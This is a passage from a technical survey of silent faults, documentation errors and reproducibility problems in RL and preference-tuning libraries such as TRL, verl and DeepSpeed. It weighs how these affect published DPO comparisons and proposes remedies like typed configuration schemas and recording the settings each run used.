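Xu and colleagues ran the tool on four libraries and reported 14 inconsistencies to the developers, who had confirmed 11 by the time of writing. Alignment libraries have many conditions of this kind, such as the one between verl's `kl_loss_coef` and `use_kl_loss`. But the 14 inconsistencies don't show how often documentation and code disagree, and the tool doesn't check for wrong defaults, wrong formulas or anything else that involves only one option.

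### Option changes and review concerns

Pan's study has the most detailed figures for RL libraries. It covers verl, TRL, OpenRLHF, NeMo-RL, slime, ROLL and AReaL, and counts 426 option changes using a program that reads the places where each library registers its algorithms, at every commit to the main branch. The total combines additions, removals and new defaults, so it isn't clear how many were changed defaults.

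Each change could have made the documentation outdated, but the total doesn't show how often that happened. Pan compared the program's results with each library's documentation to find algorithms the program had missed, but the study doesn't count contradictions.

The program also misses some code changes, such as NeMo-RL's corrected KL gradient. Pan found 9 of the 37 methods in the final count by searching for citations of papers, after the program had missed them.

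Pan also read the review threads of 88 merged pull requests that added recent methods to the libraries. In 39 of them (44 percent), someone other than the proposer raised a concern about tests or documentation. Only concerns about design or interface were more common, appearing in 50.

The 44 percent measures how often reviewers raised concerns about tests or documentation, so it is not a rate of bad documentation. Reviewers mostly complained that something was missing, not that it was wrong. They raised these concerns before the merge, and in 49 of the 88 cases the proposer revised the code. Another 17 pull requests drew no reply from anyone but the proposer, so no reviewer could have raised a concern there. Careless reviewers would also raise fewer concerns, which would make their project score better on this measure than one with careful reviewers.

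### Reports of failed training

Users opened 7,075 issues and discussions in the seven libraries between January 2025 and October 2026. Pan searched the title and first 800 characters of each for keywords related to thirteen kinds of training failure, and 648 threads matched. One reader read these and found 48 in which the user had seen training fail, or 0.7 percent of all threads.

In 23 of the 48 reports, the user described a collapse or divergence but named no cause. A typical example is a loss that turns into NaN, the value computers use for an undefined number. Another 12 reports name the mismatch between engines, and the remaining 13 cover five other problems, such as responses that get longer or shorter during training.

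Pan calls these counts lower bounds. To check whether the keyword search had missed any reports of failure, the reader also went through 250 random threads that it had skipped, and found none. The true share among all 6,427 skipped threads could still be as high as 1.2 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, so the search may have missed up to 77 reports. The total is then probably between 48 and 125, which is less than 2 percent of all threads.

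The 48 reports of failed runs overlap with library faults to an unknown extent. A learning rate that is too high can make training collapse even if the code is correct. And when a user points out a wrong line of code without describing a failed run, Pan classifies the thread under bugs, not among the 48.

### Why silent faults are missing from issue trackers

Bugs that crash training get developers' attention. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu et al., 2025) describes a crash in DeepSpeed's gradient accumulation that stopped OpenRLHF users from training Llama models. One developer called it "a serious bug" and another asked for a workaround. The offloading fault, in the same part of DeepSpeed, did not stop any runs and remained for nineteen months.

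To notice a silent fault, a user needs a correct result for comparison, and usually there isn't one. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* points out that what counts as correct output depends on the function, its input and the context of the call. In RL, a disappointing score also has many possible explanations besides a library fault, including the random seed, the reward and the learning rate. Users who blame their own settings have no reason to open an issue. Some of the 23 unexplained collapses that users did report may well be due to library faults.

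*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) examined 1,168 issues from the repository of TensorFlow, an older and much larger project, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs, or 6.6 percent. This figure includes only bugs that somebody had noticed.

A count of issues can also miss faults that people have discovered. It would miss the offloading fault, for example, which was pointed out in a comment on a code change. Pan notes that chat groups and companies' internal repositories leave no public trace. An issue count also gives the same weight to a fault that spoiled one run as to one that spoiled thousands.

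Research papers don't provide the missing data, because authors seldom write up runs that went wrong. Verma describes the field's published record as the small fraction of runs that worked.

### Bugs in the software beneath the libraries

Yu, Niu and colleagues collected 308 resolved bugs from three packages that spread training over many GPUs: 168 from DeepSpeed, 131 from Colossal-AI and 9 from NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. Each was a closed issue that developers had labelled a bug and linked to a merged fix. Two of the researchers classified the bugs independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

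The most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect functionality and failed builds. "Incorrect functionality" means the program runs normally but gives wrong output, so it is the category closest to a silent fault. In one such case, Colossal-AI's data loader kept returning the same prompts.

Four root causes were the most frequent:

- API misuse, where code calls a function incorrectly or the function's design overlooks how people will use it
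- configuration errors, such as a communication buffer that Colossal-AI set to 12 terabytes and later reduced to 12 megabytes
- incorrect implementation of an algorithm
- missing preconditions, where the code doesn't check for a case it can't handle, such as a single GPU

Other bugs came from splitting work over many machines, such as when one process cleared data that another was still using. Almost every root cause could produce any of the four most common symptoms (the fourth is poor performance), so knowing the symptom does little to narrow down the cause.

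Developers fixed 48 percent of the bugs by changing ten lines or fewer, not counting tests, documentation and blank lines. (The abstract gives "< 10" lines, but the analysis includes fixes of exactly ten.) About 20 percent needed more than 50 lines. A serious bug can have a short fix, as the offloading fault shows.

The study gives a good picture of the bugs that developers find and fix, but it can't show how many remain. The offloading fault, for example, was still in DeepSpeed when the study came out in June 2025, so it could not have been in the sample. The study also doesn't list documentation errors among the root causes.

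### Five versions of one algorithm

Another approach is to run several implementations of the same algorithm and compare the results, which can reveal faults nobody has reported. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this for PPO in classic RL, where a program learns to play video games. They tested OpenAI's original Baselines code and four popular libraries: Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou.

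Each implementation played 56 Atari games, with five training runs per game and the same hyperparameters, for a total of 1,400 runs and about 10,000 GPU hours. Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines beat a professional human tester in half of their runs. RLlib and Tianshou did so in fewer than 15 percent.

Even the three good implementations differed significantly in nine games. Testing 56 games at the usual 5 percent threshold should produce about three false alarms, so some of the nine differences may not be real. Four remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests: Atlantis, ChopperCommand, DoubleDunk and Krull.

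Hundal and colleagues then read the code and found three differences among the good implementations. Two of them, in how the libraries clip gradients and average them over processes, turned out not to matter. The third was the maximum length of a game. Baselines relied on an older game package with a higher default limit than the 108,000 frames in the other two libraries. Setting the same limit removed the significant difference in three games:

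| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines, original limit | Baselines, 108,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| DoubleDunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |

The higher limit more than doubled the score in Atlantis and made the scores in DoubleDunk and Tennis much worse. It was a default in a package that the library called, and nobody had chosen it as part of PPO.

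Scores still differed in the other six games. In ChopperCommand, Baselines scored 841 points while the other two scored more than 5,500. After Hundal and colleagues reported the results, the developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL found two more differences, in timeout handling and value clipping, that might explain the remaining gaps.

The result most relevant to documentation is Tianshou's poor performance, which its developers traced to a misleading code example in their repository. Hundal and colleagues had followed each library's examples closely, as a careful user would, and this example was enough to make a standard algorithm rarely beat a human.

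Hundal and colleagues also repeated part of a study that recommends settings for DDPG, an RL algorithm for continuous movements, but used a different implementation. The study had found a best network size, reward scale and batch size for a simulated running robot. In the repeat, only the batch size still performed best. They describe the other two outcomes as "flipped", which is too strong, because the settings that had been best now tied with at least one alternative and did no worse than any other. With five runs per setting, the test may also have been too small to detect a difference.

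PPO implementations for Atari games may not be representative of alignment libraries. Alignment libraries copy from one another, which should make them more alike, but they also choose different defaults for the same method. In the one close comparison available, OpenRLHF's SFT matched verl's only after two fixes. Still, the Atari results show that the same algorithm name and reported hyperparameters don't guarantee the same training, even for a mature method in well-known libraries.

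### What OpenAI's papers on PPO left out

Language model researchers ran into a similar problem before GRPO existed. OpenAI released the code for its first RL work with human feedback, from 2019. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023; later version in ICLR Blogposts) describes an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's learning curves with newer software. The reproduced curves nearly matched the originals, but only after a close reading of the released code.

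The code always samples a fixed number of tokens, continuing even after the model produces the end-of-text token. Hugging Face's Transformers library can stop at that token, so a reproduction that doesn't change this setting trains on different responses. The code also divides the model's raw scores by the sampling temperature before it computes log-probabilities. In an informal test without this step, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

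In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's later work on summarising Reddit posts and listed more than 20 implementation details, some of which are guesses. OpenAI trained for a million episodes, but the dataset has only 116,722 prompts, so Huang and colleagues assume that the program reshuffled and reused them. They also suspect that a summary without an end-of-text token received a fixed score of −1. The reward model learns to score a text only at that token, so its score is meaningless without one.

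They found one apparent contradiction between OpenAI's paper and its code, in the random starting weights of the reward model's last layer. With $d$ for the width of the model, the two versions are

$$\text{paper: } \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{d+1}\right) \qquad \text{code: } \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{d+1}}\right).$$

Huang and colleagues call the paper's version a typo, but it may match the code. The second number in this notation can be either the variance or its square root, the standard deviation. If the paper gives the variance and the code gives the standard deviation, the two are identical. Anyone counting discrepancies has to make decisions like this, so two careful people could reach different totals.

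Many of the more than 20 details on the list are things that a paper could reasonably leave out, and a few are just observations about the data, so this is not a list of errors either.

### Mismatches between papers and their code

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, collected paper-code discrepancies more systematically. They searched issues that users had opened in repositories linked to a paper, as well as reports by people who had tried to reproduce a published result.

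| Stage | GitHub issues | Reproducibility reports |
|---|---|---|
| Material searched | 10,636 issues in 1,890 repositories | 171 reports |
| Candidates from a language model | 232 | 132 |
| Discrepancies after a manual check | 59 | 65 |
| Discrepancies after a check against paper and code | 42 | 50 |

The result is 92 real discrepancies from 72 papers, mostly in AI. About a quarter concern the loss.

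The two columns suggest that the number of discrepancies found depends heavily on whether anyone looks for them. The issues yielded one discrepancy for every 45 repositories, while the reproducibility reports yielded one for every 3.4 papers, about thirteen times the rate. Part of this difference may be due to the small language model that made the first selection from the issues, which could have missed some discrepancies. The papers that people choose to reproduce may also be unusual.

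Baumgärtner and Gurevych then had three language models look for further discrepancies in 20 papers from the dataset, and checked the results by hand. Together with the known cases, this gave 129 distinct discrepancies, more than six per paper. The average for papers in general is probably lower, because all 20 were in the dataset for having at least one known discrepancy. The people who first reported a problem in these papers had evidently missed most of the others.

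Language models can't yet reliably count discrepancies on a larger scale. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also created 543 artificial discrepancies by altering real code, and tested 22 models on both sets. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7 percent of the real discrepancies. GPT-5 found 70 percent of the artificial ones, but it had also generated them. Newer models would probably do better. The models had the most trouble when a paper left out something important that the code does, because code is full of details that no paper needs to mention.

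Counts also depend on how a discrepancy is defined. Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude bugs, as well as defaults that a user can change to match the paper. Their count would leave out DeepSpeed's lost gradients and verl's token-level averaging. Oddly, their definition would also treat the faulty version of TRL's IPO loss as faithful and the repaired version as a discrepancy.

### What one can say about frequency

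There is fairly strong evidence that documentation errors and silent faults have occurred repeatedly in the most widely used alignment libraries, and that people who check carefully tend to find more of them than issue trackers contain.

The available counts are not enough to estimate a percentage for either documentation errors or silent faults, or to call them rare or common. The low figures, such as failure reports in less than 2 percent of threads, come from places where silent faults seldom show up. The high figures come from papers with known problems or from Atari games.

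A first estimate of the error rate in documentation would take little work. Suppose someone drew 100 documented options at random from one TRL release, compared each description with the code and found five errors. The 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 2 to 11 percent, which is wide but far better than what is known now. Estimating the rate of silent faults would be much harder, because an option's description can be correct while the arithmetic behind it is wrong.

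## What the faults mean for published preference-tuning results

A fault in a library doesn't spoil every paper that used it. Four questions help to decide whether it could have changed a paper's conclusion:

1. Was the fault in the version that the researchers used?
2. Did their configuration trigger it?
3. Did it affect one side of the comparison more than the other?
4. Is the difference it made larger than the variation between seeds, and large enough to cancel the claimed gain?

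A "no" to any of these is usually enough to clear the paper's ranking. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the scores that two methods would get from correct code, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ the changes that the fault causes. The researchers then measure

$$\text{gap} = (s_A - s_B) + (d_A - d_B).$$

A fault that lowers both methods' scores by five points does not change the gap between them. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each method has $n$ runs, the gap between their mean scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. With one run per method and a $\sigma$ of 2 points, that is 2.8 points, so a fault that changes the gap by less than that is hard to distinguish from variation between seeds.

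For TRL's IPO fault, the answer to the first three questions is clearly yes, because every run with the IPO loss triggered the fault and it affected no other method. The fourth question remains unanswered because there was only one run per setting.

### A seed fault in a comparison of DPO variants

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares SFT, DPO, several DPO variants and RL in OXRL, a library written for the purpose. The code, configurations and raw results are public. The main benchmark is GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems, and the models are versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. After the runs finished, Li found a silent fault, reran part of the study and published both sets of results. This makes it possible to answer all four questions.

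PyTorch's `DistributedSampler` decides the order of the training examples, using a seed of 0 unless the calling code passes another. OXRL never passed it the seed from the user's configuration, so setting that seed had no effect.

Every SFT and preference-tuning run triggered the fault. Three DPO runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, configured with different seeds, each scored exactly 51.18 percent. Anyone who trusted the configuration would have concluded that the seed barely affects DPO results.

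The fault affected both SFT and the preference methods. RL was largely unaffected because the model generates its own responses in RL training. The three RL runs scored 57.5, 57.9 and 58.6 percent.

Once the seeds worked, DPO's average fell from 51.18 to 49.08 percent, while SFT's barely moved, from 54.66 to 54.36. SFT's lead over DPO grew from 3.5 to 5.3 points. Li reports that the ranking stayed the same, with SFT first, then IPO, KTO, DPO and SimPO.

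Three repaired runs are too few to show whether DPO's drop of 2.1 points is larger than the normal variation between runs. Their standard deviation is 0.61, which would make the old score a clear outlier, but the score would be ordinary given the standard deviation of 2.27 in a separate set of five DPO runs from the same study.

The ranking at 1.5 billion parameters still holds, but the ranking at 7 billion is less secure because Li repeated runs only at 1.5 and 3 billion. SimPO goes from worst at 1.5 billion to best at 7 billion, where it scores 85.8 percent against 83.9 for DPO and 76.4 for SFT, but these are in effect single runs. At 3 billion, two repaired DPO runs scored 16.5 and 12.4 percent, about four points apart. Given that variation, SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7 billion may well be luck, though its nine-point lead over SFT is probably real.

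Of the two gradient accumulation faults, only the averaging fault could affect Li's comparison. Li used DeepSpeed's ZeRO stage 3, which the offloading fault doesn't affect. But the runs accumulate gradients over eight micro-batches of one example each, the arrangement in which the averaging fault distorts SFT most. That fault doesn't affect DPO, for reasons given below, so it would distort only the SFT side of the comparison. The released code should show whether OXRL's SFT loss has the fault.

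### Does any variant beat DPO?

Li also trained DPO and 19 variants five times each at 1.5 billion parameters. None of the variants beat DPO by a statistically significant margin, and Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

The test was too weak for that conclusion. Li corrects for 19 comparisons, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026. With five runs per method, a variant would then need a true advantage of about 3.4 standard deviations to pass the test four times out of five. At the typical spread in these runs, that is roughly seven points, whereas Li states that the design can detect one point. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, and a variant called DPOP scored 3.9 points higher. Gains of this size would usually fail such a test even if they were real.

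According to Li, 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same training loss on all five seeds because of the sampler fault. Yet every variant has a spread in its scores of 0.6 to 5.1 points. Identical training followed by deterministic evaluation should give identical scores. Until somebody explains this discrepancy, the significance tests deserve little weight in either direction.

The only significant result was that SimPO did worse, by 11.5 points, and beta is a likely reason. Li ran SimPO with a beta of 0.1, which is DPO's usual value, and a margin parameter, gamma, of 0.5. SimPO's loss sets a target lead for the preferred response of gamma divided by beta, which here is 5 nats per token. SimPO's developers used betas of 2.0 to 2.5 and ratios between 0.12 and 0.8. Li's settings were therefore not SimPO's published defaults, although Li writes that each variant used its own.

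*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* avoids this problem by tuning every method separately. It compares eight preference losses after the same SFT stage, with at least six values of beta and four learning rates for each. Four of the losses are pairwise: they depend only on how much higher the preferred response scores than the rejected one. The other four are pointwise and adjust each response's score separately, raising the preferred one and lowering the rejected one.

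The table gives each method's best result on two tasks. In the first, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model summarises Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compares its summaries with reference summaries. In the second, Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B answers difficult prompts, and a judge model compares its answers with those of a fixed opponent. The last column gives the 95 percent interval.

| Method | Type | Summaries, win rate (%) | Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | Interval |
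|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 to 3.2 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 17.1 to 20.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 17.5 to 20.6 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 19.6 to 23.4 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 18.9 to 22.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 15.5 to 19.1 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 13.6 to 16.7 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 13.7 to 16.8 |
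| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 11.9 to 15.0 |

On summaries, seven of the eight methods are within 2.4 points of one another. On Arena-Hard, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. A random ranking would do this once in 70 times, and the same split appears with Mistral 7B, so chance is a poor explanation. The intervals for the pairwise methods overlap, and the true uncertainty is larger because the intervals reflect the choice of prompts but not the variation between training runs.

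SimPO's lead over DPO is much smaller in this table than in the original paper. *SimPO* (2024) reports a lead of 7.5 points on Arena-Hard for Llama 3 8B, starting from the base model. Here the lead is 2.5 points for the closely related Llama 3.1, and it could be noise. The comparison isn't exact, because the base models and the tuning differ.

Tuning mattered more than the choice among pairwise losses. In their original form, ORPO and ASFT have no beta. Adding one and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. In an earlier experiment on another benchmark, giving ORPO a separate SFT stage raised its score from 14.8 to 24.1 percent, compared with 23.4 for DPO. A paper that tested only the original ORPO would have reported a large advantage for DPO.

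IPO tied with DPO even though the study defines IPO with summed log-probabilities, like TRL's faulty version. If the study's code follows that definition, a wide enough search over beta can apparently make the summed loss perform as well as DPO.

### How much depends on beta and the learning rate

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski et al., 2026) tests a single method, DPO, over a grid of learning rates and betas, using TRL to train five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It scores the results on eleven benchmarks, including an Elo rating.

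For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings in the main grid were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would win 84.5 percent of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO's whole improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model rated below the SFT model.

A library fault that changes what beta means, or a change to the default beta, has the same effect as training with a different beta. The harm can easily outweigh the benefit of choosing a better loss. TRL's default beta of 0.1 is two and a half times the largest value in the grid that all five models shared (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04).

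There is also no single good setting to copy, because the best learning rate changed with model size, and settings tuned on one preference dataset did not carry over to another. At 4 billion parameters, scores on chat benchmarks were best with a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-7}$, while scores on benchmarks with fixed answers were best with a rate five times higher.

Mahadik and colleagues also found that validation loss, the loss on held-out preference pairs, is a poor guide to choosing settings. On average, the setting with the lowest loss had a chat score 62 percent of the way from the best to the worst, and for the smallest model it had the worst score. One reason is that DPO's loss depends on beta. For the same model, a pair with a margin of 10 has a loss of 0.64 when beta is 0.01 and 0.31 when beta is 0.1. Choosing the lowest loss therefore tends to favour large betas.

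### The same method with different scores

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose HyPO, a DPO variant that ignores the reference model's comparison of two responses when that model gives the wrong one a higher probability. They chose their settings by validation loss from two learning rates and two values of beta. Like SimPO's developers, they trained a DPO baseline on the UltraFeedback preference data and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The scores below are win rates in percent, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

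| Starting model | DPO, SimPO's developers | DPO, Yuan and colleagues | Difference | SimPO's claimed lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 | 22.6 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8 | 35.1 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2 | 24.3 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3 | 40.9 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

In three of the four cases, the gap between the two papers' DPO scores is larger than the gap between SimPO and DPO in the first paper. With the Mistral base model, the newer DPO baseline beats the 21.4 percent that SimPO's developers reported for SimPO. SimPO also scores higher in the newer paper and still beats DPO in all four cases, so this doesn't show that its lead was false. But a new method's higher score is weak evidence of an improvement when the baseline is copied from another paper.

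Differences in evaluation could explain part of this. Yuan and colleagues generated the answers with a newer release of vLLM. SimPO's developers warn that an updated version of Llama 3's tokeniser sometimes makes vLLM put two start-of-text markers before a prompt, which can change the scores. According to SourcePulse's *SimPO by princeton-nlp*, a third-party summary of the project, users need version 0.6.2 of the AlpacaEval package to reproduce the results. SimPO's developers also recommend tuning the learning rate first, and pass on a suggestion from researchers at Meta that a beta of 10 may work better than the 2.0 or 2.5 in the paper.

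Users have also had trouble replicating results from Hugging Face's Alignment Handbook, a collection of training recipes built on TRL. In *Can't Reproduce MT Bench Results*, a user downloaded a finished handbook model, scored it on MT-Bench and got about 5.7 instead of the published 7.81. The user did no training, so a fault in the training code can't explain the gap. The difference is over two points on a ten-point scale, whereas papers in this field report gains of a few tenths. In May 2024, another user reported on Hugging Face's issue tracker that they could not find the released weights from the comparison of KTO, IPO and DPO.

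Other replications succeed. The handbook's developers published a DPO model called *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*, and someone else ran the recipe with a different seed and published the result under the same name. The two models have validation losses of 0.5042 and 0.5026 and rank 75.4 and 76.2 percent of the held-out pairs correctly. The recipe is clearly repeatable, but two runs of the same code share its faults, so their agreement is not evidence that the code is correct.

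### What papers disclose

To answer the first two questions of the test, a reader needs to know the library's version or commit, the exact loss, the value of beta, and how the software split each batch, but few papers give all four.

Li comes close to full disclosure, giving formulas for the main losses, the optimiser's settings, the number of accumulation steps, the DeepSpeed stage and a configuration file for every run. This openness also exposes the weak points. Readers can tell that SimPO ran with DPO's beta only because the paper includes a table of settings.

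The model gemma-2b-zephyr-dpo came with little more than the name of the handbook's recipe. In *Question*, a thread on the model's page, a user called eengad asked whether its beta was 0.1, which eengad took to be the handbook's default. Someone replied that it was 0.01, from the original recipe, and that the newer recipe probably used 0.05. The recipe's name could therefore have meant any of three values, spanning a tenfold range. The reply also linked to a fixed commit of the configuration file, which settles the value permanently.

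Yuan and colleagues name the Alignment Handbook, TRL and DeepSpeed, list the values of beta they tried, and have released their code, but their description of the software gives no version numbers. Unlike most papers, theirs reports that the main runs used ZeRO stage 1 with the optimiser's data offloaded to the CPU. In this setup, DeepSpeed's offloading fault could discard part of the gradient.

The timing also fits, since the paper came out in February 2026 and the fault was in DeepSpeed from September 2024 to April 2026. An installation from before September 2024 would not have had the fault.

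Whether the configuration triggered the fault depends on the number of micro-batches per GPU. Each update used 128 pairs, spread over one to four GPUs. On four GPUs with 16 pairs per micro-batch, each GPU would process two micro-batches and the fault would have no effect. With four pairs per micro-batch, each GPU would process eight, and only the first and last would contribute to the update, so three quarters of the pairs would be ignored. Yuan and colleagues adjusted the micro-batch size to the available memory and don't report it.

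The paper reports that some configurations were run again with ZeRO stage 3 and no offloading, and that the losses and win rates matched well, but it gives no figures. This is the right check, and the match is evidence against a serious problem. Either the fault wasn't active or DPO tolerates it better than SFT does.

Even if the fault was active, it probably wouldn't overturn HyPO's main claim. HyPO and its own DPO baseline ran in the same trainer, so the fault would have harmed both. Some of the other baselines are models that SimPO's developers had released. Those from the original 2024 paper predate the fault, so it would have put HyPO at a disadvantage against them. A more important caveat is that HyPO's headline gain combines the effects of three changes. With Llama 3 8B, the full method beats DPO by 10.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but the new loss alone accounts for only 4.5 of them.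 The rest comes from a better reference model and an extra margin.

RL papers have the same gaps. Hugging Face's settings for reproducing GSPO take the clipping limits from the GSPO paper but the beta of zero from a comment on a verl pull request. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) assume token-level averaging in their proofs because they describe it as the standard GRPO loss in common packages. As evidence they link to the `main` version of TRL's documentation, which changes as TRL does, but they also print the formula, so their proofs remain clear regardless. A single sentence can be enough to document a choice, as when Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) state in *Sample What You Say* that they leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

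### How far the evidence from SFT and RL carries over

The direct evidence about preference tuning is limited mainly to TRL's IPO correction, which changed a ranking, and Li's seed fault, which changed scores but apparently no ranking. The largest measured damage, the deflated SFT baselines, comes from a different kind of training, and not every fault found there can also occur in preference tuning.

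The averaging fault can't affect DPO the way it affects SFT, because DPO's loss is an average over pairs, not tokens, and libraries normally put the same number of pairs in every micro-batch. It can still weaken the SFT model from which DPO starts, but all the methods in a comparison usually start from the same one.

The gradient error in GRPO's KL penalty doesn't affect DPO either, because DPO has no separate KL term to differentiate. The mismatch between vLLM and the training software doesn't matter when training on a fixed dataset of pairs, because nothing is sampled. But the rules for averaging over tokens do have a counterpart in DPO, the choice between summing and averaging log-probabilities.

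The offloading fault can also affect DPO, since it discards gradients regardless of which loss produced them. Its effect on DPO could be smaller or larger than on SFT. A DPO run on UltraFeedback has only about 480 updates, so it has little time to make up for lost examples. But DPO mostly adjusts behaviour the model already has, so it may need fewer examples.

All this makes widespread error in published DPO rankings less likely than the SFT results might suggest. Most comparisons run every method through the same trainer, so shared faults largely cancel. Rankings are more at risk when the fault is in one method's loss, as with IPO, or when a baseline comes from a different library. But a shared fault can also affect methods unequally. DPO has to keep a reference model in memory and SimPO doesn't, so DPO may need smaller micro-batches on the same GPU. With the offloading fault active, DPO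 would then lose more of its gradient than SimPO, even in the same library with the same total batch size.

When a typical paper reports a gain of a few points over DPO, poor tuning is a more likely explanation than a library fault. Beta and the learning rate have large measured effects in every library, whereas a given fault affects only certain versions and configurations. The offloading fault is the main possible exception, because nobody seems to have published DPO results with and without the repair.

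## Remedies: what each check would have caught

After a run finishes, a library fault and poor tuning are hard to tell apart because both leave the score a few points too low. The most useful checks therefore run earlier, and the earliest read the configuration before the model loads.

### Rejecting a bad configuration

A typed schema lists every option a library accepts, with its type, its default and sometimes its allowed values. Here is a small one written with pydantic, a Python package for checking data:

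```python
class GRPOSettings(BaseModel, extra="forbid"):
    beta: float = 0.0
    loss_type: Literal["grpo", "dapo"] = "dapo"
```

Suppose a user wants a KL penalty but types `betta: 0.04`. With this schema, the program stops and reports `betta` as an unknown option. A loader that accepts unknown options would store `betta` in a dictionary where no code reads it, and the run would train with beta at zero. The schema also rejects `beta: high`, which has the wrong type, and `loss_type: grop`, which is misspelt. The schema needs `extra="forbid"` because pydantic ignores unknown options by default.

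Forbidden combinations of settings need their own rules. In verl, for instance, raising `kl_loss_coef` has no effect on the loss while `use_kl_loss` is off, and a rule could reject that pair. But the coefficient has a default, so the rule has to distinguish a value the user set from one the library filled in. Another rule could reject a beta of zero in DPO, because the model learns nothing at that value.

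Libraries differ in how strictly they check settings. The *Schema Reference* for Frankenstein Transformer, a small training project, forbids unknown keys at every level of the configuration file and has separate rules for each optimiser's settings. The training platform Oumi also rejects unknown fields, but fills in omitted settings from a preset that depends on the model and the method. TRL's options are arguments of a Python class, so Python raises an error for a name that doesn't exist. verl and early versions of torchtune check at least the name of the loss.

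NVIDIA's *Design and Philosophy* explains that NeMo-RL's configuration types served only as hints for a developer's type checker, so that old files with obsolete options would still load. NVIDIA is now moving the configuration to pydantic, and both styles coexist. According to *Configuration Conventions*, a guide for NeMo-RL contributors, defaults belong in the configuration file and not in the code. The code reads a required setting such as `precision` directly, so if someone misspells it in the file, the program fails when it looks for the correct name. Optional settings don't have this protection.

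Yu, Niu and colleagues recommend stronger input validation because configuration errors were among the most frequent causes of the bugs they studied. Stronger validation would have done little to catch the faults in the five cases. A file with `loss_type: ipo` and `beta: 0.1` was valid both before and after TRL repaired its IPO loss, and a script that leaves `beta` unset is valid whatever the default is.

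### Keeping descriptions in step with the code

Documentation can also be generated from a schema. ArcticTraining's *Configuration* page shows the pydantic model itself, including defaults. A pull request to Axolotl, a fine-tuning library built on TRL, moved each option's description into the schema and added a script that turns the schema into a reference page. If a developer changes a default, the page changes the next time someone builds it.

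Generating documentation from code keeps names, types and defaults accurate, but people still write the descriptions. Axolotl's *Config Reference* begins with an option called `strict`, which is off by default. Its description is about overwriting the configuration file from the command line, so users can't tell from the entry whether Axolotl rejects misspelt options.

Where people write the defaults by hand, an automated check can find each phrase such as "defaults to 0.04" in a function's description, compare the value with the default in the function's signature, and block a code change if the two differ. This would stop a developer from changing beta to zero while leaving the old number in the description. It would not have caught the sentence about truncated importance sampling on TRL's GRPO page, because that sentence describes the default in ordinary prose.

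Running the documentation's examples as tests would catch other errors. The launch command with the non-existent `--server_ip` option would fail at once. The example that labels prompts `"code"` and then looks for `"coding"` would run without an error, so the test would catch the mismatch only if it also required every prompt to receive a reward.

Pan uses a stricter check for the catalogue of RL methods. A program detects every algorithm option in the tracked libraries, and the catalogue's build fails until a person has assigned each new option to a method. A library could do the same with its own documentation, so that nobody could add an option or change a default without editing the page, though the check wouldn't catch an inaccurate edit.

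### Recording what ran

Users can guard against changed defaults by saving the value of every option after the library has combined its defaults, the configuration file and the command line. If they also record the commit of each library, a reader can work out years later which loss a "default" run used.

Researchers don't always keep a run's settings with its code. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), a paper on explaining a model's internal activations in words, gives an "intended" batch size for one of its baselines, but states that the launch arguments weren't kept with the code and that the final settings should be checked against archived records.

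*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, is a better example. It pins the whole software stack in a container image, lists the exact commits of Megatron-LM and the inference engine SGLang, and tabulates the settings for all eight training stages. The image also contains a few patches to those two packages, so the commits alone don't identify the code.

A saved configuration can show which runs a known fault affected, but it can't detect the fault. For the HyPO paper, the DeepSpeed version and micro-batch size would have shown whether the offloading fault was active. A saved configuration can also be wrong, because it lists the settings the user requested, which the code may not have used. In OXRL, it would have listed a different seed for each run, even though the data sampler always used seed 0.

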